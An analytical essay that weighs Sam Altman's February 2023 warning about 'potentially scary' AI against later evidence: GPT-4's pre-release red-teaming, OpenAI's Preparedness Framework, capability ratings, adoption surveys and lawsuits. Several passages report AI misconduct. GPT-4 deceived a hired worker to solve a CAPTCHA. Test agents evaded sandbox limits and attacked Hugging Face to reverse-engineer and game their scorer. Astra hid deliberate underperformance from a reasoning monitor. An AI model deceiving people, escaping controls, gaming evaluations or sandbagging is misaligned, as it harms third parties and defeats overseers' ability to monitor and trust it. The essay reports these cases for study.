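# Sam Altman's February 2023 warning about "potentially scary" AI tools

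## What Altman wrote in February 2023, and what he knew

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk among its early funders, and is a former president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. ChatGPT answers typed questions and requests in fluent prose. OpenAI released it with little publicity in November 2022, and a million people signed up in the first five days, as Willison (2025) recalls. On the weekend of 18 and 19 February 2023, Altman posted a thread on Twitter (now X) about how society would adapt to such tools. Most of the thread was cheerful. Press coverage focused on one sentence, in which he wrote that the AI tools of the day were not very scary but that "potentially scary" ones might not be far off.

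### The thread

Altman first wrote that he expected the world to adapt to AI tools "pretty quickly", because the benefits (and the fun) had "too much upside". He then listed the benefits in a post that Landymore quoted with some scorn in *OpenAI CEO Says AI Will Give Medical Advice to People Too Poor*: less time spent on email, AI medical advisers for people who cannot afford care, students learning with ChatGPT, and AI memes. Landymore objected that chatbots made things up far too often to give anyone medical advice. Altman conceded that the tools were still "somewhat broken", but according to Neowin's *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman says we are not far away*, he thought OpenAI should show them to the world early because the company needed the public's input and repeated attempts to get them right.

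Altman called the transition "mostly good" and compared it to the move from a world without smartphones to a world with them. That comparison is the closest the thread comes to giving a timescale, but it is a loose one, since smartphones took most of a decade to go from novelty to default even in rich countries. He added that people would be tempted to go "super quickly", which frightened him because society needs time to adapt to something so big.

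Users had already been sharing screenshots in which ChatGPT seemed to take political sides. Altman wrote that it should be neutral by default but lean either way for users who wanted that. People were also "coming away unsettled from talking to a chatbot" (quoted in Business Insider, 2023), even when they knew what was really going on.

The sentence that made the headlines comes from a post dated 19 February, which TechSpot (2023) embedded in its report. Altman wrote that institutions need enough time to work out what to do, and that regulation "will be critical and will take time to figure out". He said current tools "aren't very scary", but "we are potentially not that far away from potentially scary ones". He also said it was critical to have time to understand what was happening, how people wanted to use the tools, and how society could "co-evolve" with them.

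*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman frets over 'potentially scary' A.I. tools* (Mollman, 2023) reported these posts alongside others from the same weekend, in which Altman hoped that people of the future would judge the present generation leniently. Those other posts are about moral progress across generations in general and are not part of the thread. The headline combined them with the warning, which makes Altman sound as if he were apologising in advance for AI.

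### The fortnight before

On 7 February, Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, announced a new version of its search engine Bing with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. A week later the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for two hours. The chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife, and Roose came away "deeply unsettled", as Mollman (2023) recounted in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft said long chats could confuse the model, and by the weekend of Altman's thread it had limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. In a 16 February post about who should decide how AI systems behave, OpenAI said the human reviewers who help train ChatGPT must not favour any political group.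 Altman's remarks about bias and unsettled users were therefore replies to complaints made that week.

Holden Karnofsky, who had written at length about the dangers of advanced AI, asked in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* whether the threats and declarations of love from Bing's chatbot were the first signs of those dangers. He answered "yes and no". Altman's "not very scary" is closer to "no", at least for the tools then in use.

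Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had called for regulation earlier that month, in a 5 February interview with TIME. When the interviewer asked whether government involvement at this stage might hamper innovation, she replied that it was "not too early", TechNewsWorld reported.

Altman had made the case for regulation eight years before, in much more detail. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, a March 2015 blog post, he argued that every government should regulate the development of "superhuman machine intelligence", and that the United States would need a new agency to do it. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain checkpoint, regulators might require developers to work only on computers cut off from any network, to have a human approve each round of a program's self-improvement, and to submit parts of their code to outside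 review. He admitted he was not very optimistic that any of this would work, except to guard against accidents. He also thought such intelligence was "probably still decades away".

The thread is vaguer than the 2015 post but more urgent. It repeats none of the post's proposals, and "decades away" has become "not that far away". But the two phrases refer to different things, since the post was about machines that surpass humans, and a tool can be scary long before that. Altman's tone also varied a good deal in early 2023, and the thread falls somewhere between two of his other statements. In January he had said that the bad case for AI was "lights-out for all of us", as Bove (2023) reported, and in the week before the thread he predicted that AI would be the greatest force for economic empowerment, according to Fortune (2023).

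### What the essay added

On 24 February, five days after the key post, OpenAI published Altman's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). Altman defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The essay repeats much of the thread, some of it nearly word for word. Altman again argues that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions "time to understand what's happening" and lets society and AI "co-evolve". He also returns to the idea about political bias, proposing cautious default settings that users can change within wide limits.

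The essay connects the wish for time with the practice of releasing products early. Altman argues, roughly, that powerful AI will make the world change much faster, and that people adjust better to a series of small changes than to one large one. He adds that developers and the public learn what a system does by using it, since most expert predictions in the field have been wrong. He concludes that a developer should release each stronger system as it comes and correct mistakes "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI calls this strategy iterative deployment. Altman still describes it as a "long-held strategy" in *Our principles* (2026), where he traces it to the company's nervousness about releasing GPT-2, an early language model.

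In the essay, Altman also distinguishes how soon AGI arrives from how fast it improves afterwards, and writes that many at OpenAI think the safest combination is an early arrival followed by slow improvement. Part of the reason is a possible "compute overhang". If AGI comes late, the world will have built up a great deal of spare computing power, which the first such system could use to improve rapidly. This argument that hurrying now may slow progress later is in tension with the thread in which Altman called going "super quickly" frightening. The two are consistent only if releasing early does not itself speed up the race that follows.

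Parts of the essay go well beyond the thread. Altman writes that OpenAI will operate as if AGI posed a risk to humanity's survival. He wants independent audits before new systems come out, and possibly limits on how fast developers increase the computing power they use for training. He adds that the balance of benefits and harms could shift, and that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment, but he does not say what would count as such a shift. Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, likened this to an oil company that has no regrets and no plan to stop drilling, but promises to get everything right at some indefinite date. He worried that a company in this position would wait for a final proof of danger that never comes.

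### What OpenAI already had

Most people who read the thread were judging AI by ChatGPT, which then ran on a model called GPT-3.5. Altman already had a better model, GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and the attached system card, a document on the model's risks and safeguards. When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 23 days after the key post, it was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

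In that same August OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack the model and look for dangers. More than 50 took part, from fields that included cybersecurity, chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, disinformation, law and healthcare. Their findings were mixed:

- On nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. Its answers were often too vague to use, however, and nobody could get it to design a new biochemical substance.
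- On hacking, it could explain flaws in short pieces of code and draft convincing phishing emails. It did poorly at building the programs that exploit such flaws.
- The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could survive on its own. Its staff let the model run code, reason step by step and delegate to copies of itself, and asked whether it could earn money, copy itself to new servers and avoid shutdown. It could not. In one exercise it did persuade a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by claiming to have a vision impairment.

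OpenAI called the result on autonomy preliminary. The Center could not train the model further for the task, and it worked with versions weaker than the one OpenAI released.

Early versions of GPT-4 also answered almost anything. Nathan Labenz, an outside tester who got access in August 2022, described his experience in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, written after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. When Labenz played an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, by name. He told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4 but that the company did not have it under control, and that without progress on safety the next generation might be too dangerous to release. This is only Labenz's account, and he sounds disgruntled in places because OpenAI removed him from the project for talking to outsiders, including a board member. Still,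 it indicates that OpenAI received a warning very like Altman's before ChatGPT came out, though it is unclear whether that warning reached Altman.

All this changes how "not that far away" reads. GPT-4 is a poor candidate for the scary tool, since on OpenAI's own evidence it gave wrongdoers only modest help and failed as an independent agent. It may even have been one of the "current" tools. Microsoft had said only that Bing's model was more advanced than GPT-3.5, but Stratechery guessed in *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* that it was GPT-4, which Microsoft confirmed in March. Altman was more probably thinking of GPT-4's successors. If so, he was judging how far away they were from GPT-4, a model ahead of the one his readers knew, and he had had six months to see how much one new model could improve on the last. OpenAI did not date the individual tests, so he may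 not have had every result by 19 February, but he was not relying on ChatGPT alone.

His advantage had limits. OpenAI had used much smaller models to forecast accurately how well GPT-4 would predict text and how many problems it would solve on part of a coding test. But it reported no such method for dangerous abilities, and wrote that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict".

The temptation to go "super quickly" was a concern at OpenAI too. The company said it spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4 in March partly because it feared a race in which safety standards would fall. It also asked expert forecasters how the way it released GPT-4 would affect that race. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow it, as would quieter publicity.

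### Four claims

The thread makes four claims that evidence can bear on.

1. The AI tools of February 2023 are not very scary.
2. Potentially scary ones may not be far off.
3. Society needs time to adapt.
4. Regulation will be critical, and will take time to work out.

Only the claim about scarier tools is purely a forecast. Altman's claim that current tools are not very scary is an assessment of the present, though it implies a forecast that they will do no grave harm as people keep using them. His claim that society needs time is a recommendation about pace, based on the factual premise that people and institutions adapt slowly. That premise is slightly at odds with the thread's opening, where he predicted that adaptation would be quick. Presumably he meant that individuals would take up the tools fast and institutions would lag. His claim about regulation combines a recommendation that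 governments regulate with a forecast that they will be slow to do it, and the forecast could prove right even if the recommendation is bad.

Altman weakened his main forecast by using the word "potentially" twice, first about how soon the tools might arrive and then about whether they would be scary. He therefore claimed only that tools that might frighten people could possibly arrive before very long. To refute that, a critic would have to show that no such possibility existed in February 2023, which nobody could do. The sentence fits a probability of 5 per cent as well as one of 95, and it gives no date and no test for "scary". A forecast such as "by the end of 2025, more likely than not, a model will be able to copy itself to new servers and pay its own way" could have turned out to be false. OpenAI had the material for such a forecast, since the Alignment Research Center had tested for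 exactly that ability, and OpenAI later set thresholds for dangerous abilities in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing models for severe risks.

A Twitter thread shouldn't be held to the standards of a forecasting tournament, and a company may have good reasons not to describe an unreleased model, but Altman's later warnings were loose too. By January 2024 he was calling the speed at which society would have to adapt "potentially a little scary", according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman says it's 'potentially a little scary'* (2024). In a later remark, which Windows Central quoted, he said that the absence so far of a "really scary giant risk" did not mean there would never be one, which is true but would be true in any year. The 2023 forecast could still have proved wrong, because "not that far away" would look foolish, even without a date, if frontier models had stayed at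 the level of GPT-4 for ten years.

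## Evidence from laboratory tests and accidents during testing

The thread gave no test for deciding whether a tool was "scary", but OpenAI published one ten months later, in the December 2023 first version of its Preparedness Framework. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), followed in April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying its wording to new models in September 2026.

### What OpenAI counts as dangerous

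The framework covers only severe harm, by which OpenAI means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research, including work on the model itself). OpenAI tracks an ability if it is measurable and has a plausible path to severe harm. The harm must also have been impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

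Much of what unsettled people in February 2023 falls outside this definition. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not fit the definition, and a chatbot that urges a columnist to leave his wife would not meet it either. The framework also sets no danger level for a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, which the Alignment Research Center looked for in GPT-4. OpenAI lists that ability as a subject for research.

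For each of the three tracked abilities there are two levels. A model with High capability significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, and one with Critical capability opens a new route "with no ready precedent". In cybersecurity they come to this:

- High: the model removes a bottleneck that limits how many attacks people can mount. It might run whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the search for useful software flaws and the writing of code that exploits them.
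- Critical: with no human help, the model can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

At the High level, OpenAI must protect the model against theft and have safeguards against misuse before release. In cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself before its staff use the model on a large scale. At the Critical level, the safeguards must also cover development, and OpenAI has to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

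The Preparedness Framework is much firmer than anything in Altman's thread, but it leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation using "holistic judgment", the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High standard "super vague", since it only requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which could be required at any level of danger. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as it admits this publicly and remains more careful than the competitor. OpenAI is therefore rating its own product, and it has a motive to rate the risk low because a high rating means cost and delay. It perhaps also has some motive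 to rate the risk high, because calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful.

### The first High ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could. If that is right, Altman's claim that current tools were not very scary held for GPT-4 and everything OpenAI built in the two years after it, at least for catastrophic risks.

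In July 2025, three months after saying its models were on the cusp of High capability in biology, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could operate a web browser and other software for its user. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as having reached that level, but wrote in its system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

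The biology rating still rests on indirect evidence, because answering questions about laboratory work does not show that a model can help someone grow a pathogen. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, with four sets of such questions. On one set, 322 questions about failed virus experiments, Astra scored 56 per cent. The threshold was 31 per cent, roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile scores. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four sets, though on one of them only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI suspects that two of the sets have become too easy to be very informative, and it acknowledges that studies of people working in real laboratories could change the conclusion.

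The first High rating in cybersecurity came in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Two months later OpenAI's rival Anthropic went further and withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software.

Anthropic's own claim of that leap is weak evidence by itself, and the restriction was brief. In June, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

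### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each model worked as an AI agent, pursuing its task over many steps with tools such as a command line. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of autonomous AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack.

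According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator access to several server clusters, and took a limited amount of private data along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days. The agents also used accounts on four other services, a detail OpenAI (2026) added to its first public statement a week later. By 19 July, the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

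OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff repaired it without understanding what the agents had been doing there, and testing resumed. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the break-in and about eight weeks after its staff had seen the first signs.

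OpenAI first said that the agents had tried to get the answers to their test. It then invited in two nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that had tested GPT-4. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

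Most of these agents had exercises that turned out to be impossible. Within hours they found a way to produce the required answers without solving the exercises. But their reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they got the answers and fail them for cheating. The investigators concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it. In OpenAI's version of the test, the scorer did not check how answers were produced, so the attack could not have improved any score.

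The transcripts contain little sign of hostility to people. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, wrote in a summary under the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some refused to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical". Others noted that it was outside their task and joined anyway. I don't find the apparent lack of hostility reassuring, because it means a few hundred agents can do this sort of damage when all they want is to pass a test.

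METR reports several limits to its investigation. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could redact anything that was not already public. There was so much material that the investigators left much of the reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable. METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its wording, though it stands by its conclusions.

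OpenAI had also weakened the safeguards on purpose to measure the most the models could do. In a later test, the models' tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with ChatGPT's normal setup. The incident is therefore poor evidence about what ChatGPT would do for a member of the public. It is better evidence against the essay's assumption that early release lets developers make their mistakes while little is at stake. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the harm came before the stage at which developers are supposed to learn from iterative deployment.

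Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, thought OpenAI was enjoying the attention. He called its disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. He may be right about the tone, but publicity cannot explain the attack itself, because Hugging Face had detected it and made it public before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

### Astra and the Critical level

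On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was then unreleased and had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Some people thought this was late. Platformer had reported in July that AI safety experts saw the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models were already at the Critical level. Their view had some merit, because the agents had planned and carried out a long attack on a real company, which is close to the second of the two Critical conditions. The argument depends on whether Hugging Face's systems were defended well enough to meet that condition.

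OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later. The final ratings in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement.

The strongest evidence for the Critical rating comes from trials in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into a widely used web browser in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the real product's protections, so they had Astra attack the official release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. It also took over a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours. In both cases it used previously unknown flaws.

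Irregular, an outside security company, reported less dramatic results. It gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI described success against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI seems to have interpreted its definition cautiously, which is the right way to err, but another company with the same results could have rated the model High.

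A high score proves that a model has an ability, but a low score is now weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the model could be doing badly on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

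After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It disclosed the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. With Astra, it stopped only the work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over cybersecurity.

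OpenAI's response still fell well short of a halt. It released Astra 27 days after the first warning, at first limiting the model's most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. When it announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, it already suspected that Astra had reached that level.

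The new controls soon failed. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, and OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). This escape was much less serious than the July attack, but by then OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which agents under test had acted on the internet without permission. Some of these incidents affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

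### Counting the months

The time between Altman's "not that far away" warning and the first scary tool depends on which event one counts as that tool's arrival.

| Candidate for the first "scary" tool | Date | Months after the thread |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 |
| OpenAI first treats a model as High in biology | July 2025 | 29 |
| OpenAI first treats a model as High in cybersecurity | February 2026 | 36 |
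| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from the public | April 2026 | 38 |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | 41 |
| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical capability in Astra | August 2026 | 42 |
| OpenAI confirms the Critical rating | September 2026 | 43 |

If GPT-4 counts as "potentially scary", Altman's forecast came true almost at once, but GPT-4's own test results are evidence against counting it. The other candidates all fall between 29 and 43 months after his warning. Whether that is "not that far away" depends on what one expected. It is soon by the standard of the smartphone, Altman's own comparison, and very soon compared with the "decades" in his 2015 post. It is a long time for anyone who thought he meant the next model or two.

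A stricter reading of the warning could require actual harm on the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of these incidents came close to that, so by this definition the scary tool had not arrived by December 2026, 46 months after the thread. But Altman wrote "potentially scary", which describes a dangerous ability better than a disaster, and on that reading he was right within four years.

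Judging Altman's forecast this way is awkward because his own company wrote most of the criteria, and wrote them after the forecast. If OpenAI had required proof that a model helps real novices before treating it as High in biology, there would be no 29-month entry. The Hugging Face attack is the candidate least open to this objection, since another company suffered it and reported it first.

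## Evidence from public use on whether society had time to adapt

While OpenAI was testing its models from GPT-4 to Astra, the public was also having to get used to AI tools. Altman had expected people to adapt "pretty quickly", but he also feared that change would come too fast for them. There is plenty of evidence on how many people took up the tools, and it mostly supports his optimism. There is much less evidence on whether people and institutions have adapted by changing their habits and rules.

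### How fast people took up AI

When Altman posted the thread, ChatGPT was less than three months old and had about 100 million monthly users, by a widely repeated outside estimate. OpenAI's later figures count weekly users, a stricter measure. The company reported more than 300 million in December 2024 and 500 million at the end of March 2025. By August 2025 the number was close to 700 million, according to ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, quoted in Willison (2025). By early December 2026 it was over 1.2 billion, with more than 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025 but was about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

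These are the company's own numbers, and someone who asks ChatGPT one question a week counts the same as someone who works with it all day. Surveys are better for comparing AI with earlier technologies. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed just over 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online in August and November 2024. They took their wording from a US government survey that had asked people since 1984 whether they used a computer at work or at home. They then compared the technologies by years since the first mass-market product, which they took to be the IBM PC (1981), the commercial internet (1995) and ChatGPT.

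After two years, nearly 40 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request). The internet took about five years to reach that level and the PC about 12, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, a summary of the study. Most of AI's lead over the PC came from use outside work, where AI had reached 34 per cent after two years and the PC only 5 per cent after three. Use at work was similar, at 27 per cent for AI and 25 per cent for the PC.

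Bick and colleagues attribute much of the difference to cost. A computer in 1984 was an expensive purchase, whereas ChatGPT is free and runs on devices people already own. The speed of adoption is therefore weaker evidence of how much people value AI than it looks.

People who answer online surveys may also be unusually keen on technology. To check for this, the economists compared their results with a survey for which the Pew Research Center recruited people by postal address, including some without internet access. In that survey, 27 per cent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024, close to the 29 per cent the economists found later in the year.

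The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in 2026, raised the estimate of adoption in late 2024 to 45 per cent and found that AI had spread faster than the PC at work too. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) have since published quarterly figures in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, which show adoption reaching 62 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

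Altman compared the transition to AI tools with the one to smartphones. The Pew Research Center's *Smartphone Adoption and Usage* found that 35 per cent of American adults owned a smartphone in May 2011, nearly four years after the first iPhone. Two years later, 56 per cent did. Generative AI reached the same share of working-age adults about three years after ChatGPT's launch, roughly half the time smartphones took, partly because so many people already had smartphones to use it on. If anything, Altman underestimated how quickly people would start using AI tools.

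The comparison with smartphones is weaker for how often people use the tools. Smartphone owners tend to carry their phones all day. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), nearly 90 per cent of American AI users use AI every week, but only about a quarter use it daily.

### Schools, courts and employers

None of these figures measures whether institutions have adapted. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that 80 per cent of students at one elite American college were using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch. That is very fast uptake, but a school has adapted only if it can still find out what its students know, and the figure would be the same whether teachers had redesigned every exam or none.

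About a quarter of American workers told Bick and colleagues that they used AI for their jobs, but only 5.4 per cent of firms were using it in February 2024, according to the latest official business survey the economists could cite. The surveys were some months apart and asked different people, but the economists think many workers were bringing in the tools themselves, without any decision by the firm. If so, much workplace adoption happened before employers had settled who checks the output or what staff may paste into a chatbot.

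Firms have since taken up AI for writing text quite quickly, but it is less clear whether use at work is still growing. Of the surveys that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks, one found a fall in the share of workers using AI, while two found that the share was still rising towards 50 per cent.

Courts are only starting to work out what a chatbot's maker owes users. The largest group of state lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT's users dates from October 2026, almost four years after the product came out.

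### Going "super quickly"

OpenAI waited about seven months after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

These numbers measure different things. A developer could test every model for seven months and still release one every two weeks if it had enough of them in progress at once. Some releases are also variants of one model at different sizes and prices. Google's pace shows how often users, and anyone writing rules for them, have to deal with something new, but it is not evidence that Google skimped on testing.

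OpenAI has also sped up its releases. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra 13 months after GPT-5. OpenAI released smaller updates in between, such as GPT-5.6, which came out in early July 2026, according to CTV News, two months before Astra. Version numbers are partly marketing, so the intervals are a rough guide. Still, a school that rewrites its rules once a year would have faced several new models between revisions. Research has also lagged behind the releases. Bick and colleagues ran their main surveys in 2024, and the journal version appeared in 2026.

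Altman's comparison with smartphones also missed that OpenAI can change the model behind ChatGPT for everyone overnight, whereas a phone bought in 2012 stayed more or less the same until its owner replaced it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew all its earlier models from ChatGPT at once. Many users were furious because they had grown attached to one of them, GPT-4o, which had a warmer manner. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within about a day. Altman conceded that the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout", as Futurism reported, and said it had learned a lesson about changing a product overnight for so many users.

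That was a small case of what Altman had warned about in 2023, and his own company caused it. OpenAI had no technical need to remove the old models on the day it introduced the new one.

### Unsettled users

In the thread, Altman wrote about people who felt unsettled after talking to a chatbot, shortly after Bing's chatbot had declared its love for a journalist. By 2025 the more common problem was that people liked the chatbot too much. Altman told an interviewer that some users "actually felt like they had a relationship with ChatGPT", and that a far larger group had got used to it supporting them and validating what they said. This attachment is well established, since Altman admits it and the protests over GPT-4o confirmed it, but whether it does lasting harm is much less certain.

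A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, as 404 Media wrote in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or both, and a one-time survey can't show which. About 93 per cent had at least one strong friendship in person, which suggests that AI has not replaced friends for most young people but offers little evidence about the other 7 per cent, who may be the ones at risk.

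The accusations in court are much more serious. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

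The states still have to prove these allegations. That will be difficult in individual cases, because among more than a billion users some will fall into delusions or take their own lives whatever a chatbot tells them. But with that many users, even a rare harm would affect many people. If ChatGPT seriously harmed only one weekly user in a million, that would be about 1,200 people, and a company could easily miss a problem that rare in testing before release.

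### Does early release buy time?

OpenAI's answer is iterative deployment. If the company had kept its models in the laboratory until 2026, the public's first experience of AI would have been something like Astra. Instead, people had more than three years with weaker systems. They learned that chatbots make things up, and OpenAI learned that users become attached to them, which no laboratory test was likely to reveal. Building in secret and releasing everything at once does look worse.

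Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten in 2023, thought this was the wrong comparison. He argued that if OpenAI really wanted society to adjust step by step, it would release one AI, then wait to release the next until society had adapted and safety researchers had learned what they could. Instead, it had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch Bing's chatbot in February, and was planning to release GPT-4 within months.

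His other objection was that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline". OpenAI's money and research had advanced the whole field, he argued, so dangerous AI would arrive sooner and researchers would have less time to learn to control it. He illustrated this with Metaculus, a forecasting site whose estimate for superintelligence had moved from 2043 to 2031, though he suspected that forecasters had overreacted.

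Alexander's demand that society adapt fully before each release is too strict, since nobody could say when that had happened, and arguably it hasn't happened yet with smartphones. A weaker version of the demand is hard to rebut. OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, but its Preparedness Framework has no test of whether the public has adapted to the previous model. When it paused training in 2026, it did so because its agents had escaped their limits. Without a check on whether the public has adapted, competition largely determines how much time society gets between models.

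He also tried to construct better arguments on OpenAI's behalf, and doubted each of them.

- **Race:** A careful developer should build up a lead now and spend it later, when the models are dangerous enough to be worth studying slowly. Alexander replied that no lead had lasted, because rivals caught up within months. That has held up well. In November 2026 the top three places in Artificial Analysis's ranking went to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.
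- **Compute:** This is close to the "compute overhang" argument in Altman's essay, but Alexander's version adds that fast research uses up the easy improvements. Later progress then has to wait for bigger computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide.
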